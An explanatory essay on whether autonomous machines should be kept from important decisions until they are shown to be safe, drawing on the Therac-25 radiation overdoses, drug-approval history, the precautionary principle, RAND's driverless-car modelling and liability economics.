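# Should autonomous machines be kept out of use until they are shown to be safe?

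## What the question is, and the terms it needs

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions, or makes decisions about people, without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, aircraft autopilots, programs that assess benefit claims and some weapons fit this definition to varying degrees. *Release* means putting such a system into real use, where its decisions affect people. Many people hold that no autonomous system should make important decisions until someone has shown it to be safe. Others reply that this rule, applied strictly, would keep out machines that save lives. The argument is older than today's artificial intelligence, and one of its best-documented cases is a machine for treating cancer.

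### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian crown corporation, brought the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to market in late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from the overdoses, including one who was already terminally ill. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information about how AECL developed and checked its software, so they inferred part of their account of the company.

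The machine fires a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, the electrons treat the tumour directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, the beam strikes a target that produces X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray treatment needs roughly a hundred times the beam current of electron treatment. A rotating turntable moves the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the machine fires at X-ray strength while the turntable is in the wrong position, the beam hits the patient without being spread or filtered.

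Earlier machines guarded against this with hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam from starting when something is out of place. The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the beam's scanning. Its computer only added convenience to equipment that could run without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose to leave out some of these devices. Software positioned the turntable, checked its position and switched the beam on and off. An operator still typed in the prescription and pressed a key to begin, so the Therac-25 was only partly autonomous. But nobody approved the steps in between, and the operator sat outside a shielded room with little except the computer's display to go by.

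On 21 March 1986 a practised operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets, and Leveson and Turner explain that it could miss a correction begun and finished within that time. The turntable followed the corrected entry while the beam settings followed the old one. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam had saturated the chambers that measured it. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The doctors had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and the patient died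 five months after the accident. On 11 April a second patient at the hospital was overdosed by the same malfunction and died within three weeks.

The sixth overdose, at Yakima in Washington State in January 1987, came from a different error. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. Each pass through the routine added one to the counter, but a byte cannot hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, and a patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Nobody can now say which software error caused the first three accidents.

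AECL did have evidence on its side. In March 1983 it carried out a fault-tree analysis, a method that starts from a feared event and works back to the failures that could produce it. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. It apparently covered only hardware failures, and it excluded remaining software errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book on software safety, Leveson notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and argues that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

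This kind of confidence also made the fault harder to find. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the failure, but it modified the design anyway and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. When a patient at Yakima developed a strange striped burn that December, the hospital's staff discounted a malfunction, partly because of that figure. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the injury. After the first overdose at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing, and the hospital put it back into service four days before the second overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to find the cause, and had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault.

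The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan of correction. Hospitals went on treating patients under interim instructions, which included disabling the cursor key with electrical tape. The American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use only after the second Yakima accident. The halt lasted from February to August 1987, with an exception for patients whose need outweighed the risk. AECL's fifth and final plan added a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse. It also added interlocks on the turntable, readable error messages and a long list of software changes. The machine then returned to routine use, although nobody had proved its program correct. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987, as quoted by Leveson and Turner, that the agency could not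 be certain every dangerous software problem had gone, but that he was confident the new safeguards would prevent a catastrophe when something failed.

### Hazard, risk and the ways a design can be poor

Engineers distinguish a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm, from *risk*, which combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A full-strength beam with the turntable out of place is a hazard. AECL's fault tree included such events, but the company misjudged the risk.

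They also distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its written specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real task and setting. Both are part of *assurance*, the work (design rules, analysis, tests, review, monitoring) that justifies confidence in a system's safety. In some industries this work ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An FDA reviewer found that AECL apparently lacked documented software specifications and a test plan, so the company would have struggled to verify its software in any strict sense.

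The distinction matters because "poorly designed" can mean several things. The Yakima counter was a faulty implementation. A coding error made the program skip every 256th check, which nobody wanted. Verification is meant to find such errors, although Leveson thinks standard techniques would probably have missed the ones in the Therac-25, which depended on split-second timing in a needlessly complex program.

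The "proceed" key worked as its designers intended, but the specification was wrong. The key let an operator restart treatment with a single keystroke up to five times after a pause, even when the pause concerned the dose. At Hamilton the operator used it repeatedly while the display showed that the patient had received no dose. Comparing the program with its specification would not have revealed this error. Canadian officials asked AECL in November 1985 to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL cut the number of retries from five to three.

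A design can also be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. The Therac-20's program contained the same error that killed the two patients in Tyler. When students training on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago typed in unorthodox ways, they only blew fuses, because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. An *operating domain* is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, patients, tasks) for which somebody claims a system is safe. For software, those conditions include the hardware around it. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which the software runs, not of the software alone.

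The case is untypical because coding errors played a large part in it. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a review of the field thirty years on, holds that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. This is her judgement after three decades of working with accident reports, and she gives no figures. If she is right, requiring makers to "prove the software works" would address the smaller part of the problem.

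### Known to be unsafe, and not shown to be safe

The claim that poorly designed machines should stay out of use until they are shown to be safe combines two claims that need different defences. The first is that nobody should release a machine known to be defective, and the second is that nobody should release one whose safety is still an open question. In an FDA memorandum of 18 February 1987, the director of the agency's Division of Radiological Products wrote that AECL's plan could reasonably be expected to correct the faults behind the Tyler overdoses, but that the agency could not say it was confident about the safety of the entire system. Even if every known fault had been fixed, the machine's safety would still have been an open question.

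Almost nobody disputes the claim about known defects, at least for a new machine. The claim is slightly weaker once a machine is in service and patients depend on it. The Therac-25, for example, stayed in use for nine months after the FDA first declared it defective, and the second Yakima overdose happened during that time. Leveson and Turner decline to say when an authority should forbid a device that is also saving lives. They call this partly an ethical and political question that engineering alone cannot settle.

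The dispute is over machines that nobody has shown to be either dangerous or safe. The Therac-25 was one of them in 1983. A rule against known defects would have allowed its use until at least April 1986, when Hager reproduced the fault. A rule that required machines to be shown to be safe might have kept it out of use from the start, but only if a reviewer had read the fault tree and noticed that the software was missing from it.

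Either rule can lead to a *false approval*, which releases a system that turns out to be unsafe, as happened with the Therac-25, or a *false refusal*, which holds back a system that would have been safe and useful. The Therac-25 had real advantages over the Therac-20: its higher energy spared more of the healthy tissue above a deep tumour, and it was more compact. More than 500 patients were treated with it in Tyler before the first accident there. If the design had been sound, a refusal in 1982 would have denied such patients its benefits, and no accident report would have recorded the loss.

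One legal approach is *approval before release*, in which nobody may use a system until an authority or qualified checker accepts the evidence that it is safe. Another is *liability after harm*, in which anyone may use the system, and whoever is at fault pays for any damage. The American rules for the Therac-25 were closer to liability after harm. The FDA required only a notification before sale, in which AECL had to establish that the machine was substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a product already on the market.

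Liability did little to stop the accidents. The first injured patient, in Marietta, Georgia, sued in the autumn of 1985, but AECL did not investigate at the time. The Tyler overdoses followed in the spring. The parties to one lawsuit settled before lawyers could question the single programmer who had written the software. Hospitals had no duty to report accidents to the manufacturer or the FDA until Congress changed the law in 1990, and a government study found that the agency learned of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that occurred in hospitals. Having to compensate victims can make a manufacturer more careful only when news of the harm spreads, and here it spread mostly by word of mouth among hospital physicists. Requiring approval also has drawbacks. Leveson and Turner warn that overly strict standards can inhibit progress, tie manufacturers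 to outdated techniques and shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the government.

### Which decisions are important, and four answers

People expect a stricter standard for a radiation dose than for a film recommendation. Whether a decision counts as important depends on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it reaches, and whether those people can refuse. A decision can rank high on one of these and low on another. A wrongly stopped benefit payment is easier to reverse than a burn to the spinal cord, but one faulty rule can stop thousands of payments, and the claimants have no other office to go to. A driverless car can hit pedestrians who, unlike its passengers, never chose to take the risk. The patients in Tyler had consented to radiotherapy, but they had no way of knowing that a program had replaced the interlocks, so they could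 hardly have refused for that reason.

For decisions that are important in this sense, people give four main answers about whether and when to release a machine. Some want the maker to show that the system is safe before it is used. Others would release a machine as soon as it does better than the people or equipment it replaces, since waiting keeps the worse performer in use. A third group would release it in stages, starting with few people and close supervision, and widen its use as evidence comes in. A fourth group thinks humans should keep making certain decisions, such as whether to kill a person, however well a machine performs in tests.

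## The case for keeping machines out until they are shown to be safe

People who want evidence of safety before release rarely ask for certainty. They ask who should carry the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce convincing evidence, and they give it to the maker. If the evidence does not come, the machine stays out. Their reasons make up an argument with five premises:

1. The maker knows more about the machine than anyone else, and gains most from selling it.
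2. Many of the people whom the machine could hurt have not agreed to the risk.
3. A flaw in the program is present in every copy.
4. Some of the harm would be impossible to undo, or too quick to stop.
5. Once buyers have paid for a machine and come to depend on it, authorities find it hard to withdraw.

Supporters conclude from these claims that nobody should use the machine for important decisions until its maker has shown a competent checker that it is acceptably safe. To reach that conclusion, they must also assume, though they often don't say so, that releasing a dangerous machine is worse than holding back a good one. Most of the serious objections are to that assumption.

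### How well the premises hold

Makers can know far more about a machine's safety than its users do. With the Therac-25, AECL could see what its fault tree left out, while the hospitals had only the company's assurances. Makers may also gain from taking risks with safety. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that, with almost no rules on the computer driver itself, companies developing these cars have a huge incentive to "cut corners on safety and bet on getting lucky" until the next round of funding. This is an experienced observer's opinion, and he offered no documents from inside the companies.

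A maker also knows less about a program that has learned its behaviour from data. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) recounts how IBM's question-answering program Watson, playing the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities. Its programmers could offer several explanations but did not know which was right. A maker in that position has less of a knowledge advantage over outsiders, but outsiders have even less reason to take the machine on trust.

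The premise about consent is strongest on the road. The transport engineer Steven Shladover points out in a 2024 essay for Scientific American, *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, that the software endangers everyone else on the road as well as the passengers. A fleet of driverless cars could reduce total deaths while shifting some of the danger from passengers to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen therefore treat protecting vulnerable people from such a shift as a separate requirement, which a good average safety record does not satisfy. But pedestrians never individually agreed to share the street with newly licensed teenagers either. They accept the risk because a public authority sets the driving test and can take the licence away. So the premise supports a public decision about which machines may use the road, rather than a veto for each bystander.

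Copying a machine spreads its flaws to every unit. A careless radiographer endangers the patients of one hospital, whereas every Therac-25 ran the program with the faulty counter. Tutt adds that buyers can copy an algorithm, modify it and use it in ways its author never imagined, so a flaw can spread beyond the original product. But a maker can also send one correction to the whole fleet, and experience with one unit is evidence about all the identical ones. Copying is therefore a strong reason not to release thousands of units at once, but a weaker reason not to release ten.

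Evidence suggests that unsafe machines are hard to withdraw once they are in use. Hospitals went on using the Therac-25 long after the FDA had declared it defective. In December 2023 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, announced a recall of Tesla cars equipped with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. Shladover thought that Tesla should have to monitor drivers' gaze with cameras and confine the system to suitable roads. By his account, the company refused, and the recall only added warnings through a software update. Koopman told Congress that recalls often follow significant harm, and that frequent updates would overwhelm the agency's ability to manage safety through recalls. California, however, took away the robotaxi company Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver after it failed to report fully on a crash in October 2023. Withdrawal is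 easier when an operator needs continuing permission, as Cruise did to run its fleet, than when customers own the machines, as Tesla's did.

### Machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener gave the classic statement of the premise about irreversible harm. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) was answering people who thought that humans would always be able to correct a machine they had made.

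His main example was an IBM program that played checkers. It chose moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People could in principle work out why it made its moves, but perhaps only long after the game was over.

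That delay does no harm in checkers, but Wiener was concerned with machines whose actions have consequences outside a game. He argued that to prevent a disaster, a person needs timely information as well as a means of stopping the machine. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their limbs. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler, whose screen showed the wrong dose, was in much the same situation.

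Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His most serious case was a learning machine in charge of launching weapons in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He concluded that when an action is so fast and irrevocable that people cannot step in, they must be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

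Wiener's demand is more for validation, which checks that a machine has been given the right goal, than for verification, which checks that it carries out that goal correctly. A flawless program for maximum bottle production would still ruin the owner. The demand applies only where people cannot intervene in time. A program that stops benefit payments, for example, works slowly enough for an official to correct it if someone is watching. Wiener argued from hypothetical cases and from folk tales about wishes granted too literally, and he proposed no law. Lawyers later considered who should check a machine and by what procedure.

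### The example of drug law

Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, proposed a federal agency modelled on the FDA. Before selling certain kinds of algorithm, companies would have to show that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use and that measures were in place to prevent harmful misuse. The agency might require, for example, 95 percent statistical confidence that a driverless car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. It could also approve a program for motorways only and penalise its use elsewhere, which would make the operating domain legally binding.

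Most algorithms would not face this scrutiny. Tutt sketches a scale of five types, from programs that follow predetermined instructions to programs that can improve themselves, and suggests that the agency focus only on the most opaque, complex and dangerous. He does not discuss how this scale could miss simple but dangerous software. Programmers wrote every instruction in the Therac-25, so its software would probably have fallen into the lowest class. A filter based on how much harm a failure could do would have included it.

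Tutt gives three reasons why lawsuits alone would not be enough. Courts know roughly what it means for a person to be negligent, but have no such standard for an algorithm. They would also struggle to trace the cause of a harm. If a hiring program passes over women, the reason may be a programming error, biased data or chance. And when one company writes the code, another supplies the data and a third adapts the result, it is hard to decide who should pay. He expects compensation claims and damaged reputations to work too slowly where the harms are small but lasting, or severe but rare.

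He uses the history of drug regulation to answer people who think that approval would come too early or stifle invention. Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, the government had to prove that a label was false before it could remove a medicine from sale. A 1912 amendment on false claims of a cure required proof of intent to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold horsetail weed extract as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found for the salesman.

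In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. The mixture killed 107 people. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they marketed it. The law still favoured the maker in one respect, since a company could begin selling a drug if the FDA did not act on its application within 60 days.

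Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, tested this arrangement. According to Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA. She refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was thin and more anecdotal than clinical. While she held out, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts more than ten thousand cases worldwide, and the FDA's own history, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), links the drug to 17 in the United States.

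Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed unborn children. She refused to approve it because she lacked evidence that it was safe, and a rule that barred only known dangers would have given her no grounds to refuse. The case is therefore an unusually clear example of the stricter rule at work. Even the 17 American babies harmed by the drug were exposed through a gap in that rule. The law let doctors try new drugs on any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment, so the company had been able to give thalidomide to 1,200 physicians before approval. In 1962 Congress closed the gap by requiring the informed consent of people in trials. It also required firms to prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies, and ended the rule that a drug could be sold if the FDA did not respond.

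This history is limited evidence for an agency that approves algorithms, because Tutt tells it through disasters and leaves out useful drugs that were wrongly refused. Drug law now makes some allowance for such mistakes. Since 1987 it has let patients with life-threatening diseases and no alternative receive promising drugs before the evidence is complete. Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal procedure for approving some drugs on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the maker confirms the benefit afterwards. Meadows also notes that trials cannot reveal all of a drug's effects, so monitoring has to continue after approval.

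Programs also differ from pills in that they may change with every update after approval. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who wants it to be illegal to run a driverless car until someone has certified its autopilot, wrote in a 2017 blog post that if a system goes on learning, its certificate no longer describes it. A reader replied that the maker could freeze the program, have that version certified, and submit each new version for another check. Winfield agreed but objected that nobody could yet explain the decisions of a neural network, frozen or not. For medical software, Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, recommends a lighter and more adaptive role for the FDA, in which developers disclose how their algorithms work and hospitals and insurers help evaluate them in use. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns in *Why an Independent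 Agency and Why the FDA* that approval could become box-ticking or fall under the influence of the companies it is meant to restrain. These objections are to a particular kind of checker, and they leave the burden of proof with the maker.

### What supporters ask of driverless cars

Koopman told Congress that the industry should prove it will deliver safety before it receives favourable treatment. In a talk two years later, Koopman (2025) argued that the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, falls short of acceptable safety. In his view, a car that meets this definition is merely not dangerous enough to recall, and he compared it to something that is non-toxic rather than edible.

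His request to Congress was milder than this language suggests. He wanted companies to certify for themselves that they follow safety standards written by their own industry, one of which, UL 4600, is largely his own work. No official would have to approve a car before it drove. Companies would also have to report crashes and other incidents, and would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver.

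Shladover wants state or federal regulators to review and approve a developer's safety case before any driverless service begins. The safety case would identify the reasonably foreseeable hazards and describe how the developer has reduced the risk from each, with quantitative evidence. Congress has yet to pass a law on autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* newsletter, and a patchwork of federal, state and local rules has developed instead.

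Shladover's evidence would come from tests in real traffic with a human supervisor, so other road users would face some of the risk before any regulator had ruled on whether the vehicles were safe. Patients in a drug trial have to give informed consent, but nobody can get that from everyone on a street. Requiring proof before release therefore doesn't remove the problem of consent, but it does reduce it, because the test fleet is small and the supervisor can take over.

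### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The general idea behind all these proposals is the *precautionary principle*, which comes from environmental policy and has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator following this version may hold a machine back without proof that it is dangerous, and may also consider the downsides of doing so.

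The Wingspread Statement, drawn up by a group of scholars and campaigners in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. In its strictest reading, a regulator must refuse every machine that might do harm until the maker has proved that it won't.

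The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), though he regards the weak form as little more than common sense. The strong form, he argues, forbids any step that carries a risk of serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. But refusing a new technology is also a step that carries risks. A regulator who keeps a medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. If the principle applies to both choices, it forbids both, so the regulator can't use it to decide. It seems to give guidance only because people notice new and vivid dangers and overlook familiar ones.

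The objection fits driverless cars well. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, holds that the status quo may be as risky as a future with more technology, or riskier. One reason, *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) suggests, is that merely moving trips from old cars to newer conventional ones could make travel significantly safer, and well-maintained automated cars might do better still. If so, each year of waiting leads to deaths that could have been avoided.

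One reply to the argument that delay leads to deaths is that society does not accept such reasoning elsewhere. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes a critic who points out that a company testing a cancer drug cannot escape the rules on trials by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both arguments equally compelling. The comparison shows that the law treats deaths caused by a new product differently from deaths the product might have prevented, but not that the law is right to do so. The exceptions for dying patients suggest that lawmakers have had doubts.

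A more direct answer to Sunstein limits the strong principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and he accepts a version of this himself. A regulator who wrongly holds back a machine can usually release it later, perhaps with better information, but withdrawing a machine that has done irreparable damage will not undo the damage. Waiting keeps the choice open, which can justify accepting some losses from delay even when the expected harms of releasing the machine and holding it back look similar.

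"Irreversible" needs a careful definition, though, because every death is irreversible, including those that a delayed machine would have prevented. If a single death were enough, the principle would again forbid both using the machine and delaying it. The word has to refer to the scale of the damage, or to a loss of the ability to correct it. Some evidence must also make the danger plausible, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any machine.

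With those limits, the principle applies more clearly to some machines than to others. It clearly covers Wiener's weapon system, since a mistake could destroy a country before anyone could intervene. It mostly does not cover a program that assesses benefit claims, and the reason to check that program in advance is that it affects many people who cannot refuse it. Driverless cars are the hardest case because people will die on the roads whether or not the cars are allowed. The restricted principle therefore cannot settle the matter, and how much proof to demand of the maker depends on how many lives would be lost by waiting.

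## The case for releasing machines once they beat what they replace

Supporters of earlier release argue that people die while a better machine awaits approval. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that human error causes over 90 percent of crashes and that more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Mark Rosekind, who then headed NHTSA, asked at a symposium that year how many lives the country might lose by waiting for a perfect car. On this view, regulators should approve a machine once it does better than the people or equipment now doing the job.

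A neurosurgeon makes the same case from medical practice in a New York Times essay that Schneier quotes. Doctors stop a trial early if the treatment does unexpected harm, or if it works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. The surgeon thinks driverless cars have reached that second point. Schneier remarks that the essay reads as though the robotaxi company Waymo had paid for it. But doctors stop a trial for success only after comparing treated patients with untreated ones, so the surgeon's position also requires evidence before wide release. That evidence has to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, not that they meet some absolute standard of safety.

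### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute in California, estimated how the timing of driverless car sales would affect the number of lives lost on the road. They compared a permissive rule, which would allow sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average American driver, with two strict rules, which would delay sales until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer.

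The model behind the comparison is simple. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, the user supplies the assumptions:

- how fast traffic would grow without driverless cars, and how the safety of ordinary cars would change
- when driverless cars arrive, how far they spread, and whether they make people travel more
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether makers can upgrade the cars already sold

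The model then estimates how many people would die each year with driverless cars and without them. The difference is the number of lives saved or lost.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 such futures. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, an article in the insurance magazine Canadian Underwriter, reports their finding that the permissive rule could prevent thousands more deaths than the strict rules over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. The permissive rule saved more lives in nearly all the futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. At best, waiting led to roughly as many deaths as the permissive rule.

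RAND describes two of these futures in detail. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They improve until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 percent of the miles Americans travel. By 2070 they save 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so the cars account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

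Most of that gap comes from how slowly people replace their cars. Under the permissive rule, nearly perfect cars appear in 2035, five years earlier than under the strict one, and by then drivers have been switching to autonomous cars for 15 years. Until then, the slightly safer cars prevent few deaths themselves. If they did a twentieth of the driving and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 185 of the 37,000 deaths a year.

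### What the estimate depends on

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the cars keep improving. With the cars accounting for 80 percent of travel at 2016 traffic levels, they would prevent about 3,000 deaths a year if they stayed 10 percent safer than human drivers, and about 27,000 if they were 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves state that their model does not predict how fast the cars will improve, so its results cannot be evidence that wide use makes the cars safer.

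Kalra and Groves of RAND argue that self-driving cars will improve faster once they are widely used. The driving programs learn largely from experience with varied roads, weather and situations, and small test fleets with safety drivers gather that experience slowly. Kalra and Groves concede that waiting might not lead to more deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but they consider this implausible. They may be right about rare situations, which a small fleet seldom meets. But a maker learns from failures only if somebody reports and investigates them, and AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, did not investigate the first injury it caused.

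If wide use does make cars safer, the argument may also justify releasing cars that are slightly worse than human drivers, which is more than its supporters want. Such cars would cause some extra deaths at first but might save many more lives later by improving sooner. Kalra and Groves raise the possibility of accepting small short-term risks for larger long-term gains. A regulator can use their model to calculate the result, but not to decide whether it is acceptable to knowingly expose today's pedestrians to extra danger for the benefit of people in 2050. Requiring the machine to be better from the start avoids this problem, provided somebody can tell that it is better. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling, and an earlier RAND study that Schneier quotes found that test driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles.

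Public opinion could also undo the benefits of early release. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She thought the right moment for release probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", so she did not endorse the permissive rule as it stood. Morrison, an outside researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told HealthDay (2017) that the decision will also depend on how far people tolerate machine errors compared with human errors.

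RAND's two detailed futures allow a rough estimate of how large this risk would have to be to favour waiting. If a backlash after early release would end the technology for good, and late release carried no such risk, early release would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash was below about 47 percent. At that level, early release would have a 53 percent chance of saving 1.1 million lives, which averages out to roughly the 580,000 that late release would save. A backlash that only delayed the cars would matter less. But in the futures where early and late release save similar numbers of lives, even a small chance of a backlash would favour waiting.

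RAND disclosed a possible conflict of interest in the study. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND states that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which went through peer review. Anyone can also try the model with other assumptions.

### Permissionless innovation

Some writers would let makers release a machine without first showing that it beats what it replaces. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours market solutions. In a passage from a 2020 book, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of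 the Day…* (2025), he compares this to treating innovators as innocent until proven guilty.

Thierer thinks that a society learns what is safe mainly by trial and error. If every new idea needs permission, he argues, people will try fewer of them, and existing dangers will last longer because nobody has found a way to reduce them. Regulators who plan for every worst case will therefore also prevent the best outcomes. Like Sunstein, he thinks that people overrate new and vivid dangers, and he adds that established companies exploit these fears to keep out competitors. One of his examples of excessive caution is the FDA's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test.

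Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense when the harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives the possession of uranium and bazookas as examples. This is close to the restricted precautionary principle that Sunstein accepts. But Thierer also counts it against precaution when the date of the harm is distant or uncertain. That could rule out precaution for Wiener's weapon system, which might do nothing harmful until the day it launched.

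Thierer's general rule would have given Kelsey no grounds to refuse thalidomide, which is a problem for the rule. He would presumably reply that the same caution also keeps out good drugs. That is a fair objection to drug regulation, but it does not show whether keeping out good drugs kills more people than letting in harmful ones.

### When lawsuits can take the place of approval

Thierer relies on existing law, including the law of damages, to deal with harm after it happens. The economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School has studied when this works. His *Liability for Accidents* (2008) starts with a company that spends *x* on precautions. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)h* is lowest. Under *strict liability*, a company must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Its expected cost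 is then also *x* + *p(x)h*, so it chooses the level of precaution that is best for society, and no official has to work out that level.

Under the more common *negligence rule*, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set the standard correctly, the company takes just enough care to meet it. But it then pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has a reason to put too many machines into use. The rule therefore has less influence on whether a company releases a machine than on how carefully the company builds it.

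Lawsuits work less neatly in practice. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or safety regulation does better.

Liability has an advantage over regulation if companies understand the danger better than officials do, because officials would be likely to set the wrong rules. The previous argument for keeping machines out drew the opposite conclusion from the maker's superior knowledge. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of regulation. Officials need to know a lot about a machine to write detailed design rules for it. If they instead require the maker to submit evidence, they can use what the maker knows, but they still have to be able to judge it.

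A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a company with $10 million could cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. A precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $1 million to society, but only $100,000 to the company. A small firm may therefore skip a precaution that is well worth its cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* notes that the problem affects large firms too, and that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of it. One remedy is compulsory insurance, because an insurer that can observe how careful a company is can charge it more for taking risks.

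**The chance of a lawsuit.** A company also takes too little care if it expects to escape some of the claims against it. It is less likely to escape them after a car crash, which the victim and the police can see, than when a benefit program wrongly turns down thousands of people who never learn why. In theory, courts can correct for this by raising damages. If victims succeed in only half of the cases where they should, the payment doubles under Shavell's formula.

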